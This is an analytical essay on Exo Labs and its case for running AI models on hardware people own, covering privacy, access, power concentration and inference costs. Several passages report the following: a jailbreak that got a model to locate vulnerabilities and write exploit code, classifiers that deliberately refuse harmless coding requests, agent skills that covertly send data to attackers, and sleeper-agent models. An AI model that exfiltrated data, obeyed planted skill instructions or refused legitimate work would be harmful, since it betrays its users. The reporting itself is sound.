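# Exo Labs' case for AI that runs on hardware people own

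## Exo Labs and what it has said in public

Alex Cheema and Mohamed Baioumy founded Exo Labs in London in 2024. The company develops exo, free software that joins several computers, mostly Apple's, to run an AI model too large for any one of them. ChatGPT and similar services process each request in a large company's data center. Exo Labs wants people to be able to do that work on machines they own. Cheema, the chief executive, has argued for this in interviews and conference talks since 2024, and the company sells businesses help with running AI on their own hardware.

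Cheema came to AI from physics and cryptocurrency. According to AI Engineer's *Alex Cheema*, a speaker profile from a conference series for software developers, he co-founded a game-automation startup at 16, studied physics at Oxford and became chief technology officer of GamingForGood. He then built infrastructure at Portofino for decentralized finance, which means trading and lending that run on a blockchain without a bank. According to CoinDesk's *Mohamed Baioumy*, also a speaker profile, Baioumy has an Oxford doctorate in AI and robotics and previously worked at several crypto startups. The profile gives the main goal of Exo Labs as "to decentralize control over AI". In 2024 the two men wrote a primer on AI and cryptography. Its topics included decentralized computing and ways to check that a remote computer really ran the model its owner promised. A wish to do without trusted middlemen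 was therefore part of the founders' background, although when Cheema tells the story of exo, he usually talks about slow laptops.

### Weights, inference and clusters

A language model is a program whose output depends on a very long list of numbers, called its weights. Developers train the model by having it repeatedly predict text and adjusting the weights to reduce its errors. Cheema told VentureBeat in November 2024 that training the largest models means six-month runs on clusters of processors that cost tens of billions of dollars. Using the finished weights to produce an answer is called inference. The model produces its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and it must read many of its weights for each token.

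Some developers, such as OpenAI with its main GPT models and Anthropic with Claude, keep their weights private and let customers use the models only over the internet. Others, such as Meta with Llama and Alibaba with much of its Qwen series, have released open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, whether or not the developer also publishes the training data and code. Local AI depends on these releases because the model runs on hardware the user owns or controls, and no request goes to an outside provider. "Frontier" ordinarily refers to the most capable models of the day, but when Exo Labs invites people to run frontier AI at home, it often means the most capable open-weight models.

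The main obstacle is memory. In *Frontier AI at Home*, a workshop at the AI Engineer Europe conference in 2026, Cheema used the example of GLM-5.1, a Chinese open-weight model released the day before. At 16 bits per weight, the model needs about 1.5 terabytes. Quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits, reduces this to almost 400 gigabytes at four bits, though the model's answers may get worse. That was still too much for one new Mac, because Apple had recently stopped selling its 512-gigabyte desktop and the next size down had 256. Running GLM-5.1 on new Macs therefore required a cluster, which is several computers connected to run one model together.

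The owner installs exo as an app on each computer, and the computers find one another. exo keeps a map of the machines and the links between them, which it uses to decide how to divide a model across their combined memory. Exo Labs' *Transparent Benchmarks* explained the simplest division in 2024. A model is a stack of layers, so each computer runs a slice of the stack and passes a small intermediate result to the next. With a single request, only one computer is busy at any moment, so this division makes room for a bigger model but doesn't make it run faster. AI Engineer's profile of the company notes that exo accepts requests in the formats of OpenAI, Claude and Ollama (a popular program for running models on one machine), so a coding tool or chat window built for the cloud can send its requests to the owner's machines instead.

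### From spare laptops to "AI should be in your hands"

Cheema says the project began "as just a curiosity". He told VentureBeat that he was doing machine learning research on an old MacBook and wondered whether using some of his own and his friends' spare devices could cut a day's run to a few hours. Connecting them revealed a second problem, slow communication between machines, which was similar to his earlier work on distributed systems. The company's *Transparent Benchmarks* gives a slightly different account, in which the devices belonged to "a few university students" and the aim was to "run and train larger models". Neither account mentions who should control AI.

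Exo Labs put its code online in July 2024 and emerged from stealth in September with a mission "to democratize access to AI", according to Tom's Hardware's *AI language model runs on a Windows 98 system with Pentium II*. This meant building "open infrastructure to train frontier models" and enabling anyone to run them anywhere. Tom's Hardware adds that the company regards control of AI by a handful of "megacorps" as very bad for culture and truth, but this is a paraphrase, and the strong wording may be the magazine's. In the November interview, Cheema said more mildly that he wanted people "to own their models and control what they're doing".

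At the end of 2024 the company began a series of posts called "12 days of EXO". The post that drew press attention was Exo Labs' *Running Llama on Windows 98*, about a Pentium II computer bought on eBay for £118.88. "Frontier AI doesn't have to run in a datacenter," the company wrote, calling the present arrangement "a transient state", and it argued that what runs on 25-year-old hardware runs anywhere. The demonstration does not support that conclusion. The model that ran well had 260,000 weights, enough for a rambling children's story. For a model with a billion weights, itself small by the standards of the time, the company estimated a speed that works out at nearly two minutes per token. The team showed that the code for inference is short and portable, which is useful to know, but the size of the weights was always the harder part. The demonstration did succeed as publicity. Hackaday's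 *Modern AI On Vintage Hardware* (2025) presented the series as an effort to let anyone run AI models anywhere, independent of the tech giants.

In *2024 Wrapped* (2024), part of the same series, Exo Labs said that "everyone should be able to run and control their own AI models" and promised a more open license for its software. In the Windows 98 post, it announced that in 2025 it would train its own model, a large version of BitNet. BitNet limits each weight to −1, 0 or 1, so the model takes up far less memory and most of the multiplication becomes addition.

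Training was still prominent in June 2025, when Cheema gave a conference talk called *Large Scale AI on Apple Silicon*. He spent much of it on the history of science, describing physicists who nudged their measurements toward a famous but mistaken result and a careful experiment on rats that other researchers ignored. He said AI research has a similar inertia, and borrowed the term "hardware lottery" from the researcher Sara Hooker, who argued in 2020 that ideas win partly because they suit the machines people already have. Cheema put the ratio of memory to arithmetic capacity on Apple's chips at around 20 times that on Nvidia's, so his team was working on a new optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the weights during training. He said it was twice as efficient per operation as Adam, the standard optimizer, but needed much more memory, which Macs have to spare. As far as he knew, nobody else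 had tried large training runs on Apple's chips.

The talk has almost nothing on privacy or power, but one choice in it bears on both. Cheema left the problem of computing across strangers' machines to other projects and said there was enough to do on "private clusters where you have a fully trusted setup". This was a notable restriction for founders with a background in crypto. A network of strangers spreads control by sharing computers among people who need not trust each other, whereas exo leaves each owner with a separate system.

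By the 2026 workshop, the emphasis had moved toward inference. Cheema now gave the mission as driving down "the cost of running frontier AI systems locally". He said open-source efforts had concentrated on training, whereas he was talking about how to run a model you already have. He argued that publishing the weights does most people little good if the only way to run the model is to buy a million dollars of hardware. He also explained that the company's name comes from "exocortex", the idea of AI as an extension of one's own brain, and asked the audience whether they would want to rent that. He still expected future models to go on learning from their owner as they ran, and Exo Labs still keeps a toolkit for distributed AI research on its code page. But his account of what the company does left out the promise of open infrastructure for training frontier models, which came first in the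 2024 mission.

The software had changed too. At the workshop, four Mac Studios, Apple's desktop workstations, ran the four-bit GLM-5.1 with every layer split across all four, so they worked at the same time rather than in turn. With this method, a model with 60 layers needs 120 synchronizations for each token, and the waiting cancelled the speed gain until Exo Labs adopted a faster way for Macs to exchange data over a cable. Exo Labs now advertises that models run faster as the owner adds devices, whereas its 2024 measurements had shown a single request slowing down as devices were added. The session also showed how finished the product was. A MacBook from the audience failed to join over the venue's Wi-Fi and joined once someone plugged in a cable, though the app warned that its version of macOS did not match the others.

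A few months later Cheema appeared at the AI Engineer World's Fair, held in San Francisco from June 29 to July 2 (AI Engineer, 2026). He sat on the opening panel of its Local AI Summit with Matthew Berman of Forward Future, Ahmad Osman of Osmantic and Joseph Nelson of Roboflow. *State of the Union* (Khalil, Cheema and colleagues, 2026), the organizer's write-up of the panel, attributes the urgency to AI agents that work for their owners all day, which make privacy, running costs and control harder to ignore. The moderator, Nader Khalil, came from Nvidia. In 2024 VentureBeat had introduced exo as a tool for people who lacked Nvidia's processors. Nvidia now makes a small desktop AI computer, the DGX Spark, and exo's home page pictures it next to the Mac Studio.

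On that page Exo Labs sums up its position as "AI should be in your hands" and calls itself "the Local AI Lab". The line is close to what Cheema told VentureBeat two years earlier. The belief that people should control the machine has been the steadiest part of the company's message, but the hardware exo supports has changed. The archived first version carried the slogan "Run your own AI cluster at home with everyday devices", with small pictures of a phone and a watch. The current version runs on Macs with Apple's own chips and, if installed from source code, on Linux. At the workshop, Cheema said the company dropped phones because inference would drain an iPhone in about an hour, and one became too hot to hold in the company's tests. In 2024, "hardware you own" could mean devices people already had at home, but the models the company now shows off need workstations that most people would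 have to buy.

### What the company sells

Exo Labs gives its software away and seeks income from organizations that want help using it. In November 2024 VentureBeat reported that the company was already offering custom services, including Macs shipped with exo installed, and expected to have a full product for businesses within a year. Today the first button on the Exo Labs home page reads "Deploy for your team", and a form further down collects details about prospective customers' models and hardware.

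It is hard to judge from outside how well Exo Labs is doing. In *Founding Engineer @ EXO*, an undated job advertisement, the company reports more than a million downloads and says demand from businesses is so strong that "we're turning customers away". It names no customers and gives no revenue, and an advertisement meant to attract engineers is weak evidence for such claims. The company's code page on GitHub, where programmers share software, shows 47,000 stars, which work like bookmarks and so measure interest better than use. VentureBeat reported in 2024 that private investors had put in an undisclosed amount, and F4 Fund's page on the startup gives no figure either.

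Exo Labs makes its political and commercial cases together when recruiting. Its *Founding Researcher @ EXO* opens with "AI is centralised", goes on to the loss of sovereignty and privacy, and then describes the product that is supposed to restore them. This is not improper, and a company may well sell something because its founders believe in it, but it means that nearly every public statement of this argument by Cheema or Exo Labs comes from people who gain if the listener agrees. That interest could grow. At the workshop, Cheema said that the company might one day design hardware or work with someone who does, and that a million exo clusters would contain enough idle computing power to be worth using.

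The conflict of interest is most direct at local.ai, a website where Exo Labs publishes measurements of models on different machines to help people choose what to buy. The company earns money from local clusters while advising people on whether to get one. To its credit, it has published results that do not flatter it. The first post of the 2024 series reported that three Macs answered a single request more slowly than one, and in June 2025 Cheema told his audience that many of the configurations on the benchmark site of the time were "just really bad". When someone at the 2026 workshop asked about spending $5,000 on a machine for the home, Cheema said he would not yet recommend it to friends unless they wanted to experiment, and that he still used Anthropic's Opus a lot.

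## Why Exo Labs wants people to own the machines that run their AI

For a monthly fee, ChatGPT or Claude gives people a better model than most of them could run at home, with no hardware to look after. Exo Labs therefore has to explain why anyone should want to own the machine. Cheema and the company argue that ownership protects privacy, secures continued access and limits the concentration of power. But part of each argument supports open weights, or stricter rules on cloud companies, better than it supports buying a computer.

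### Privacy

In 2024 Cheema had a local model read his private messages so that he could ask it whether any were urgent. "That's not something I want to send to a service like GPT," he told VentureBeat. A few weeks later, in the third of its "12 days of EXO" posts, Exo Labs made the general argument, which goes roughly like this:

- An assistant works best when it knows its owner well.
- Few people trust a closed AI company with their most intimate data, and they are right to hesitate.
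- A model on the owner's own devices can use that data without passing it to anyone.
- So a personal assistant should run on its owner's devices.

An assistant clearly needs to know things about its owner. *Texting Your AI Assistant*, from the same Exo Labs series, describes connecting the company's assistant to messages, email, a calendar, and YouTube and Netflix viewing histories. Without the calendar, an assistant could not answer "how's my schedule today?" By 2026 people wanted to give their assistants more information. On the Local AI Summit panel that Khalil and colleagues recorded, Khalil spoke of his medical records and home camera footage.

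The best objection is that a cloud company need not see any of this. Confidential computing lets people run a program on someone else's computer without the operator being able to read the program's data. The usual tool is a secure enclave, a sealed area of a processor whose memory even the data center's staff cannot read. Before sending anything, the user's device gets a signed record of the enclave's software from the chip and compares it with software that outsiders have inspected. If the two match, the device encrypts the request so that only the enclave can decrypt it.

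Illia Polosukhin, a co-author of the 2017 paper that introduced the design behind today's language models, wants to build a whole cloud this way. According to TWIML AI's summary of a podcast episode, *The Decentralized Future of Private AI with Illia Polosukhin*, his company Near AI uses enclaves to protect both the user's data and the developer's weights. A developer that refuses to publish its model might therefore still let it run in such a cloud, which would let people use a closed frontier model privately. Exo cannot offer that. Apple has run a similar system, Private Cloud Compute, since 2024. It handles requests too large for an iPhone on Apple's own servers, and Apple publishes its software for researchers to inspect. According to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026), Mark Zuckerberg also said that personal agents should have a fully private mode in which even Meta could not see the user's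 information, although Meta AI's policies at the time let the company train on nearly every interaction.

Defenders of local AI can reasonably reply that the user still has to trust the chip's designer, the people who checked the software and the company's description of what it has built. Meredith Whittaker (2026), in *Open Source*, an interview for the AI Now Institute, complained that WhatsApp sends data to its own server for processing and still calls the service end-to-end encrypted, because it counts that server as an end. Whittaker is president of Signal, a competing messaging app, but her complaint is fair because few users could tell the difference.

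The other reply is that some providers want to read the data, for a reason they consider good. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it required customers to let it keep their data for 30 days. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic explained that this allowed it to study "jailbreaks", prompts that get round a model's safeguards, and admitted that the change had hurt it with customers. A provider could run automatic filters inside an enclave, but its staff could not examine afterwards how someone had got past them. The most capable closed models may therefore be the last to become fully private.

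Local AI also leaks private information. A model contains only information from its training, so it has to search the web for something like today's share price, and the search company sees the query. Exo Labs called this a dilemma in the eighth post of its series. Companies that sell enclaves have the same problem. Tinfoil's *How We Implemented Private AI Web Search* (2026) acknowledges that its searches contain terms drawn from private conversations, and that the law can compel a search provider to hand them over. Exo Labs' texting assistant had a more obvious leak, since the owner's question and the assistant's answer traveled over the phone network as ordinary text messages.

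Exo Labs proposed encrypted search as the remedy. Search engines can turn each document and query into a list of numbers and compare the lists by multiplying and adding. Some kinds of encryption let a server do this arithmetic on numbers it cannot read. Because encrypted arithmetic is very slow, the method first sorts the documents into groups, then searches only the group nearest the query. With 100 million documents in 10,000 groups, it takes 10,000 comparisons to find the nearest group and about 10,000 more to find the best document in it, instead of 100 million. The company said this worked well for a query like "knee pain" and less well for an exact street address. It announced the method as "the best of both worlds", but few people seem to have adopted it. The project has 191 stars on Exo Labs' code page, compared with 47,000 for exo.

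Agents make leaks harder to notice. *My self-sovereign / local / private / secure LLM setup, April 2026* (2026), a post in favor of local AI, quotes security researchers who found malicious instructions in roughly 15% of the "skills" they examined, which are add-ons that teach an agent new tasks. One skill had the agent silently send data to a server that the skill's author controlled, and running the model at home does not prevent such an attack.

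The owner of a home cluster must also secure it. In *Frontier AI at Home (literally)*, the conference's written version of his 2026 workshop, Cheema reaches his machines remotely through Tailscale, a separate product that exo doesn't include. TechRadar's *BitTorrent for LLM?* warned that machines sharing a workload need safeguards against data leaks and unauthorized access. A local model can even help an intruder. In *Import AI 432*, his newsletter of October 2025, Jack Clark described prototype malware, built by the security company Dreadnode, that used a small model on the victim's own computer to find and exploit a badly configured service. Most households don't have the full-time security staff that large cloud companies employ to handle such threats.

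Exo Labs also argued in its post on agents that an assistant acting in the world should be "aligned with you" and not with a for-profit company. Owning the machine helps only partly. The owner can decide which functions the model may call, such as playing videos on a television and switching a smart plug in the company's early version. But the model's behavior comes from whoever trained it, and downloading the weights does not rule out hidden biases or "sleeper agents", which are models that behave well until something triggers them. Polosukhin wants open training as well, to rule these out.

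The privacy argument is strongest for inference itself. A local model gives an easily understood guarantee to a company that must keep documents on its premises, or to a person who doesn't want to trust anyone's enclave. Whittaker, who is sceptical of most claims for open AI, grants that running a model on site may be necessary for confidentiality. For everyone else, the argument depends on the cloud being unable to become private enough, which Exo Labs has not shown.

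### Continued access

Cheema's argument about access starts from the exocortex, the extended brain that the company is named after. At the workshop, he quoted a line he attributed to the researcher Andrej Karpathy, "not your weights, not your brain", which adapts a cryptocurrency saying about coins held by an exchange. By this argument, if people come to depend on AI as they depend on memory, and a provider can withdraw a rented model at any time, they should hold the model themselves.

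Cheema's example was a friend in cybersecurity who was doing penetration testing, which means attacking a system to find and fix its weaknesses. The friend was locked out of Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT. Cheema did not say whether the companies closed the accounts or only refused the requests, and a secondhand anecdote can't show how often this happens. But it does counter the objection that an unhappy customer can always go to a competitor, since the competitors had similar rules.

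At the summit a few months later, he said more bluntly that businesses "don't want to be told what they can do by Dario", meaning Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, or to "get rug pulled" overnight "because of some safety risk or whatever". A few minutes earlier, Joseph Nelson had reminded the audience that Fable "just came back".

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains why Claude Fable 5 was unavailable for almost three weeks. The company released Fable on June 9 alongside Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards for a small number of trusted partners. Amazon researchers found a way to get past Fable's safeguards and have it identify software vulnerabilities, and in one case it wrote code showing how to exploit one. After learning of their report, the US government ordered Anthropic on June 12 to deny both models to all foreign nationals, inside or outside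 the country. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official confirmed the order came from the Commerce Department. The government lifted the order on June 30, and Fable returned the next day.

The shutdown was not quite the rug pull that Cheema described, because Anthropic did not choose it and objected to it in public. Anthropic said that other available models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that a general standard of recalling products over narrow jailbreaks would stop nearly all new releases. Its other models stayed available throughout. Customers lost access to a model that had been on sale for three days and that they could not have run on their own cluster of Macs.

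Still, the episode helps his argument in a way he did not mention, because no government can switch off weights that are already on a disk in someone's office. The order came from a government with which the customers had no contract. It arrived at 5:21 in the afternoon, and Anthropic announced the shutdown that evening. A business in London was the kind of customer the order named. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reported that Washington had also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners.

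The providers have a different reason for their own restrictions, and it bears on the case of the locked-out friend. A request to find a way into a computer system looks much the same whether it comes from the owner's security consultant or from a thief. Anthropic uses classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor a conversation and block dangerous requests, and sets them to refuse some requests that are probably harmless. The company calls this a safety margin and made it larger for Fable than for any earlier model. The classifier it added to get Fable back online flags innocent coding and debugging requests even more often, and a less capable model answers those instead. Anthropic said it expected the refusals to frustrate users, but accepted them so that it could offer the model's other abilities widely. Cheema passes over this reasoning with "or whatever". Users can remove any comparable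 filter from a model with open weights, which helps both the penetration tester and the thief.

He could also get most of the continuity he wants more cheaply. If a model's weights are public, any company with enough hardware can offer it, and a customer who loses one host can move to another and keep the same model. Ahmad Osman, who sat on the panel with Cheema, counts rented clusters as local AI so long as the user controls the software and the weights. Others in the field generally don't use the word that way, but he has a point. Karpathy's line is about weights, and a person can have those without owning the computer. Khalil's point is that a business wants to know which version of a model it is running and to decide when to change it, and that doesn't require owning the computer either.

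Owning the machine also protects against the host and a lost connection. According to Exo Labs, exo works offline once the owner has downloaded a model, though connected tools may still need the internet. Whether the protection is worth the price depends on how likely the owner thinks it is that every host would refuse them at once. A penetration tester may have reason to worry about this. Most businesses could reasonably keep a local model as a backup and keep renting the better one, and Cheema advised the audience to use frontier models while they build something cheaper of their own.

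### Concentration of power

At the workshop, Cheema described two possible futures. In the closed one there is a "massive power law", a distribution in which a few companies have nearly all the most capable models. He said these companies will "rent seek", charging well above their costs for control of something scarce, because that is how they make the most money. To prevent this, he argued, someone has to keep models open, and people have to be able to run them without a data center. "If you don't have the compute, you can't compete," he had said in an earlier remark that TechRadar quoted.

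Others share Exo Labs' worry. Colin Raffel, a machine-learning researcher, starts his essay *Small, personalized language models as a meaningful step* (2025) from the possibility that the big AI companies mean to earn back their enormous spending by automating labor. Even the big companies now talk like this. Meta writes in *The Future is for Everyone*, "Rather than centralizing superintelligence, we should distribute it widely." Meta can say this while running some of the largest data centers in the world because it is talking about who gets to use AI. Cheema's argument is about who owns the machine, so he has to show why ownership matters.

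Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave him some support in October 2025. He wrote that the demand for computing power leaves a few providers hosting a tiny set of very large systems, over which they have significant control. He added that open weights give people some sovereignty but aren't trivial to run, and that work like Exo Labs' could let people "regain some amount of control over their AI destiny". He was commenting on a cluster made from a Mac Studio and an Nvidia DGX Spark. He was right to say only "some amount", because the cluster ran a model with 8 billion weights, a tiny fraction of the size of the systems he was worried about.

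Whittaker thinks this line of thought borrows its appeal from open-source software. Open-source software came with precise licenses that let anyone reuse and modify the code, and it arguably did spread power. People then assumed that open AI would do the same, which she calls "narrative arbitrage". But a copy of a model doesn't give people most of what they need to compete, as a copy of a program does for a programmer, because building and running AI still takes vast amounts of data, labor and infrastructure. The large companies also keep their distribution networks, their economies of scale and their power to set the standards that everyone else's tools must follow. She adds that claiming open AI spreads power distracts people from solutions that might work.

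Clark and Whittaker could both be right, because he is writing about what a person with a cluster can do and she is writing about the structure of the industry. A person might gain real independence at home while the same few companies go on dominating the market. Clark's point isn't enough to support Cheema's argument, because a "competing force" has to change what those companies can charge and whom they can refuse. Exo Labs is working on one item on Whittaker's list, the infrastructure for inference. It does nothing about data or distribution, and it now says much less about opening up training than it did in 2024.

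Competition among companies that host open models, rather than cheap inference on owned machines, may be what restrains prices. A household cannot spend the million dollars on hardware that Cheema talks about, but many companies can, and they can sell access to the models by the token. If enough of them offer the same open model, they compete with one another, and a closed developer has to compete with all of them. Customers who have never heard of exo would benefit. Home hardware becomes important to the argument if a few companies come to control hosting, or if all the hosts come under the same government's orders. Both are possible, and Cheema would make a better case by arguing from these risks directly.

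Exo Labs itself depends on other companies. In its review of 2024, it credited Apple's new M4 chips with making large models much easier to run on personal computers, and named MLX, tinygrad and DeepSeek as proof of what "community-driven AI" could do. But MLX is Apple's software, and DeepSeek grew out of a Chinese hedge fund. exo's fastest connection between machines works only on Macs with a particular kind of port, and Apple has already dropped the desktop with the most memory. Nvidia has also become a partner. Khalil and colleagues record that Nvidia gave Cheema's team a conference room at its headquarters and help from its specialists, and Cheema reported that the DGX Spark ran ten times faster after about three weeks.

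Dependence on a chip maker is milder than dependence on a cloud provider. Apple can raise the price of the next Mac Studio or stop making it, but it does not normally decide how people may use the ones they already own. Relying on Apple and Nvidia therefore does little to weaken Exo Labs' case on privacy and continued access. It does more to weaken the argument about power, because profit that once went to a model company may go to a hardware company instead.

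Dependence on the developers of open models is the more serious weakness. Exo Labs does not train the models it demonstrates. They come from companies with large clusters of their own, which cannot take back weights that people have downloaded but can stop releasing new ones whenever it suits them. Axios reported in August 2026 that Meta, whose Llama models introduced many people to local AI, would resume releasing some open models. People who had bought hardware to run Llama had no say in Meta's decisions to stop and resume.

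## Whether hardware people can buy can replace the data center

Even if companies keep releasing open models, people benefit from owning a computer only if it runs those models fast enough and they can afford it. Cheema thinks affordable computers will soon be fast enough for most uses. The cloud has a large lead, because a data center shares each machine among many users and can run closed models that are better than any people can download.

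### Why the cloud makes tokens cheaply

Inference has two phases, which strain different parts of a computer. In prefill, the computer processes the whole prompt and stores intermediate results for every token. According to Exo Labs' *NVIDIA DGX Spark + Apple Mac Studio = 4x Faster LLM Inference*, this takes a lot of arithmetic, which for long prompts grows with the square of the length because the model relates each token to all the others. In decode, the computer writes the answer. It must read the weights again for each token, so the limit is usually memory bandwidth, the number of bytes the memory can deliver per second.

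Dividing a computer's memory bandwidth by the size of the model's weights gives the maximum number of tokens it can write per second. Llama 3.1 8B has 8 billion weights of two bytes each, or 16 gigabytes. A Mac Studio with Apple's M3 Ultra chip has a memory bandwidth of 819 gigabytes a second, so it can write at most about 51 tokens a second. Exo Labs measured about 38. The DGX Spark does arithmetic four times as fast as the Mac Studio, but it wrote only 11 tokens a second because its memory bandwidth is 273 gigabytes a second.

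During decode, most of the processor's capacity goes unused. Each weight needs two operations, a multiplication and an addition, so the M3 Ultra's 26 trillion operations a second would be enough for 13 trillion weights, but its memory delivers only about 0.4 trillion. In principle, it could work on about 30 requests in the time one takes, and the DGX Spark could work on more than 350. Cloud companies exploit this by batching, which means reading each weight once and applying it to many users' requests. A person asking a single question at home has no other requests to share the reading with. Cheema gave his workshop the harshest form of the objection, which was that if the cloud were 100 times cheaper per token, a number he used only as an illustration, local AI would always be expensive.

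Mixture-of-experts models are easier to run on home hardware because they divide most of their weights into groups called experts and use only a few groups for each token. According to Exo Labs' *Running DeepSeek V3 671B on M4 Mac Mini Cluster*, DeepSeek V3 has 671 billion weights but uses 37 billion of them per token. Eight Mac Minis ran it at 5.4 tokens a second, faster than they ran the much smaller Llama 3.3 70B (3.9), which uses every weight for every token. The memory still has to hold all 671 billion weights, since nobody knows in advance which experts the next token will need. These models suit Macs, which have a lot of fairly fast memory. Nvidia's RTX 5090 graphics card has roughly twice the bandwidth of the Mac Studios at the workshop, but only 32 gigabytes of memory compared with their 512.

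The cloud's other advantage is the quality of closed models. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found the first day a publicly available closed model had matched each leading open-weight model's score. By this measure, on December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI, a research group, used a different index and found an average lag of four months since January 2026. The gap has been hard to close. Dborin, in *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, used the same kind of measure to predict that open models would reach the frontier on that date, but Raschka found them still three months behind.

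Most owners are further behind the frontier than the best open models are, because those models are too large for their hardware. Ergo has 1.1 trillion weights, so even at four bits each it needs about 550 gigabytes of memory, more than any single Mac has. In its review of 2025, Epoch AI found that the best models small enough to run on one consumer graphics card trailed the frontier by a year or less.

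### Batches at home

Cheema replied that one person can fill a batch. Grok 4.20, from Elon Musk's AI company, sets several agents to work on a single request. A program can also make ten attempts at an answer and have another model pick the best. The home machine might then handle eight requests at once, which he said would make good use of a Mac. The figures above support this, since a chip that reaches its computing limit at 30 simultaneous requests needs far fewer to keep it busy than one that reaches its limit at 350.

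But the gain would be less than eightfold. In a mixture-of-experts model, eight requests may use different experts, so the machine has to read more weights. Ten attempts also use ten times as many tokens to answer one question, and a cloud company can batch them with other customers' requests. The idea is more promising as a way to use a smaller model. Cheema pointed to work by Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, in which a model with about a billion weights came closer to the performance of larger ones as it searched through more attempts. An owner would then wait longer for an answer, on a computer that would otherwise sit idle, but need less memory, which is expensive.

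Cheema also expects models to keep learning from each user. If everyone had different weights, a provider could no longer read one set to serve many users at once, and he guessed that local AI would become ten times more competitive. But he conceded that this depends on how much of the model changes. If only a small part does, the provider can still batch the rest. On the summer panel that Khalil and colleagues recorded, Ahmad Osman still described personal weights as the next step.

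### When a model is good enough

Cheema's broader reply is that most people won't need the best model. He argues that for any one task, the value of more intelligence follows an S-curve, rising steeply at first and then leveling off. Dictation software has to be accurate and quick, and once it is, a giant model that thinks for several minutes would only make it worse. He put summaries and to-do lists in the same category. Curing diseases could keep using billions of dollars' worth of computing power, but he suggested that people might eventually do "like 99% of things locally", a figure he lowered to 90% later in the session.

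There is some evidence that hardware people can buy can replace the data center. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared open and closed models by the length of the tasks they can do, measured by how long a skilled person would need. It found that both can do tasks of less than eight hours, and that open models reach tasks of eight to twelve hours about four months after closed ones. However, Mozilla campaigns for open AI, and this kind of measure counts a task as within reach if the model succeeds half the time. Ackerman (2026), in *The Era of Local AI May Finally Be Here*, judged that local models were still behind even mainstream cloud models like Opus but "getting pretty close" for everyday work.

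But the list of tasks keeps growing. Interconnects, a newsletter that follows open models closely, says the best closed models "keep unlocking even more valuable tasks", and its author still pays for them. Around Christmas 2025, Cheema tried Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, with Opus 4.5, and it did work he had thought AI couldn't do. Each curve may well flatten as he says, but people could still spend a growing share of their money on tasks that didn't exist when he drew it. Local hardware could then run 90% of tasks but account for a much smaller share of spending.

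A good-enough open model doesn't have to run at home. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that businesses will increasingly use open models for repetitive work, but that this growth will show up in open models' share of the market for hosted access.

### What Exo Labs has run

The company has shown steady progress, though the machines have become more expensive along the way.

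| Date | Hardware | Model | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | One Pentium II PC, £118.88 | 260,000 weights | 39 |
| 2024 | The same PC | Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 0.0093 (estimate) |
| 2024 | Four Mac Minis and a MacBook Pro, about $5,000 | Qwen 2.5 Coder, 32 billion | 18 |
| 2024 | Two MacBook Pros | Llama 3.1, 405 billion | over 5, or 2 |
| 2024 | Eight Mac Minis | DeepSeek V3, 671 billion | 5.4 |
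| Spring 2026 | Mac Studios, about $40,000 | GLM-5.1, 754 billion | about 20 (estimate) |
| Summer 2026 | Four DGX Sparks | Nemotron 3 Ultra, 550 billion | 30 |

The billion-weight model didn't fit in the Windows 98 machine's 128 megabytes of memory, so the machine would have had to read most of the model from disk for every token. Exo Labs calculated the speed from a test of the disk and a slice of the model that did fit.

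The prices VentureBeat listed for the "$5,000" cluster add up to $3,995. It also reported more than 5 tokens a second for Llama 405B, but at the summit Cheema recalled 2 and said the model "wasn't useful" at that speed. His figure is easier to believe. The two laptops could hold the model only at about four bits per weight, or 200 gigabytes, and exo then had only one machine working at a time. That machine would have had to read its share of the weights for each token, so five tokens a second would have required reading 1,000 gigabytes a second. Even Apple's later M4 Max chip can read only 546.

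Cheema's speed estimate for GLM-5.1 assumed enough 512-gigabyte Macs to hold the model at 16 bits, while the version his team showed used four bits. Even that estimate was well below the roughly 50 tokens a second he thought cloud users were used to. He also warned that impressive local speeds can come from damaging the model, for example by storing each weight in a single bit or using two experts per token when the model was designed for eight.

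The GLM-5.1 demonstration depended on reducing the delay between machines. With 60 layers, two exchanges per layer and 0.3 milliseconds per exchange, the delay adds up to 60 × 2 × 0.3 = 36 milliseconds per token, which would limit the cluster to 28 tokens a second even if the arithmetic took no time. Exo Labs then adopted RDMA, which lets one computer access another's memory directly. This cut each exchange to a few microseconds and the total delay to under one millisecond per token. Adding Macs now speeds up a large model, though less than proportionally. Nextrift's *Apple Releases New Mac Studio With M5 Max and M5 Ultra* reports that four linked machines run at up to three times the speed of one.

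Exo Labs has also combined different machines, using the DGX Spark for prefill and the Mac Studio for decode. The Spark sends each layer's results to the Mac while it works on the next layer, so the Mac can start decoding almost as soon as prefill ends. With a prompt of 8,192 tokens and an answer of 32, the pair took 2.32 seconds, against 6.42 for the Mac alone and 4.34 for the Spark alone. The pair was therefore 2.8 times as fast as the Mac. Exo Labs' headline figure of "4x" is closer to the gain in prefill alone. The test also favored the pair because the answer was only a sentence or two long. At the same speeds, an answer of 500 tokens would take 14.8 seconds on the pair and 18.9 on the Mac, a gain of less than a third. The model was Llama 3.1 8B, which either machine could easily hold by itself.

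### What a year of tokens is worth

If the $40,000 cluster generated 20 tokens a second without stopping, it would produce about 631 million tokens in a year. At the summit, Cheema complained about models that cost $50 per million tokens. At that price, the year's output would be worth about $31,500, and the cluster would pay for itself in about 15 months.

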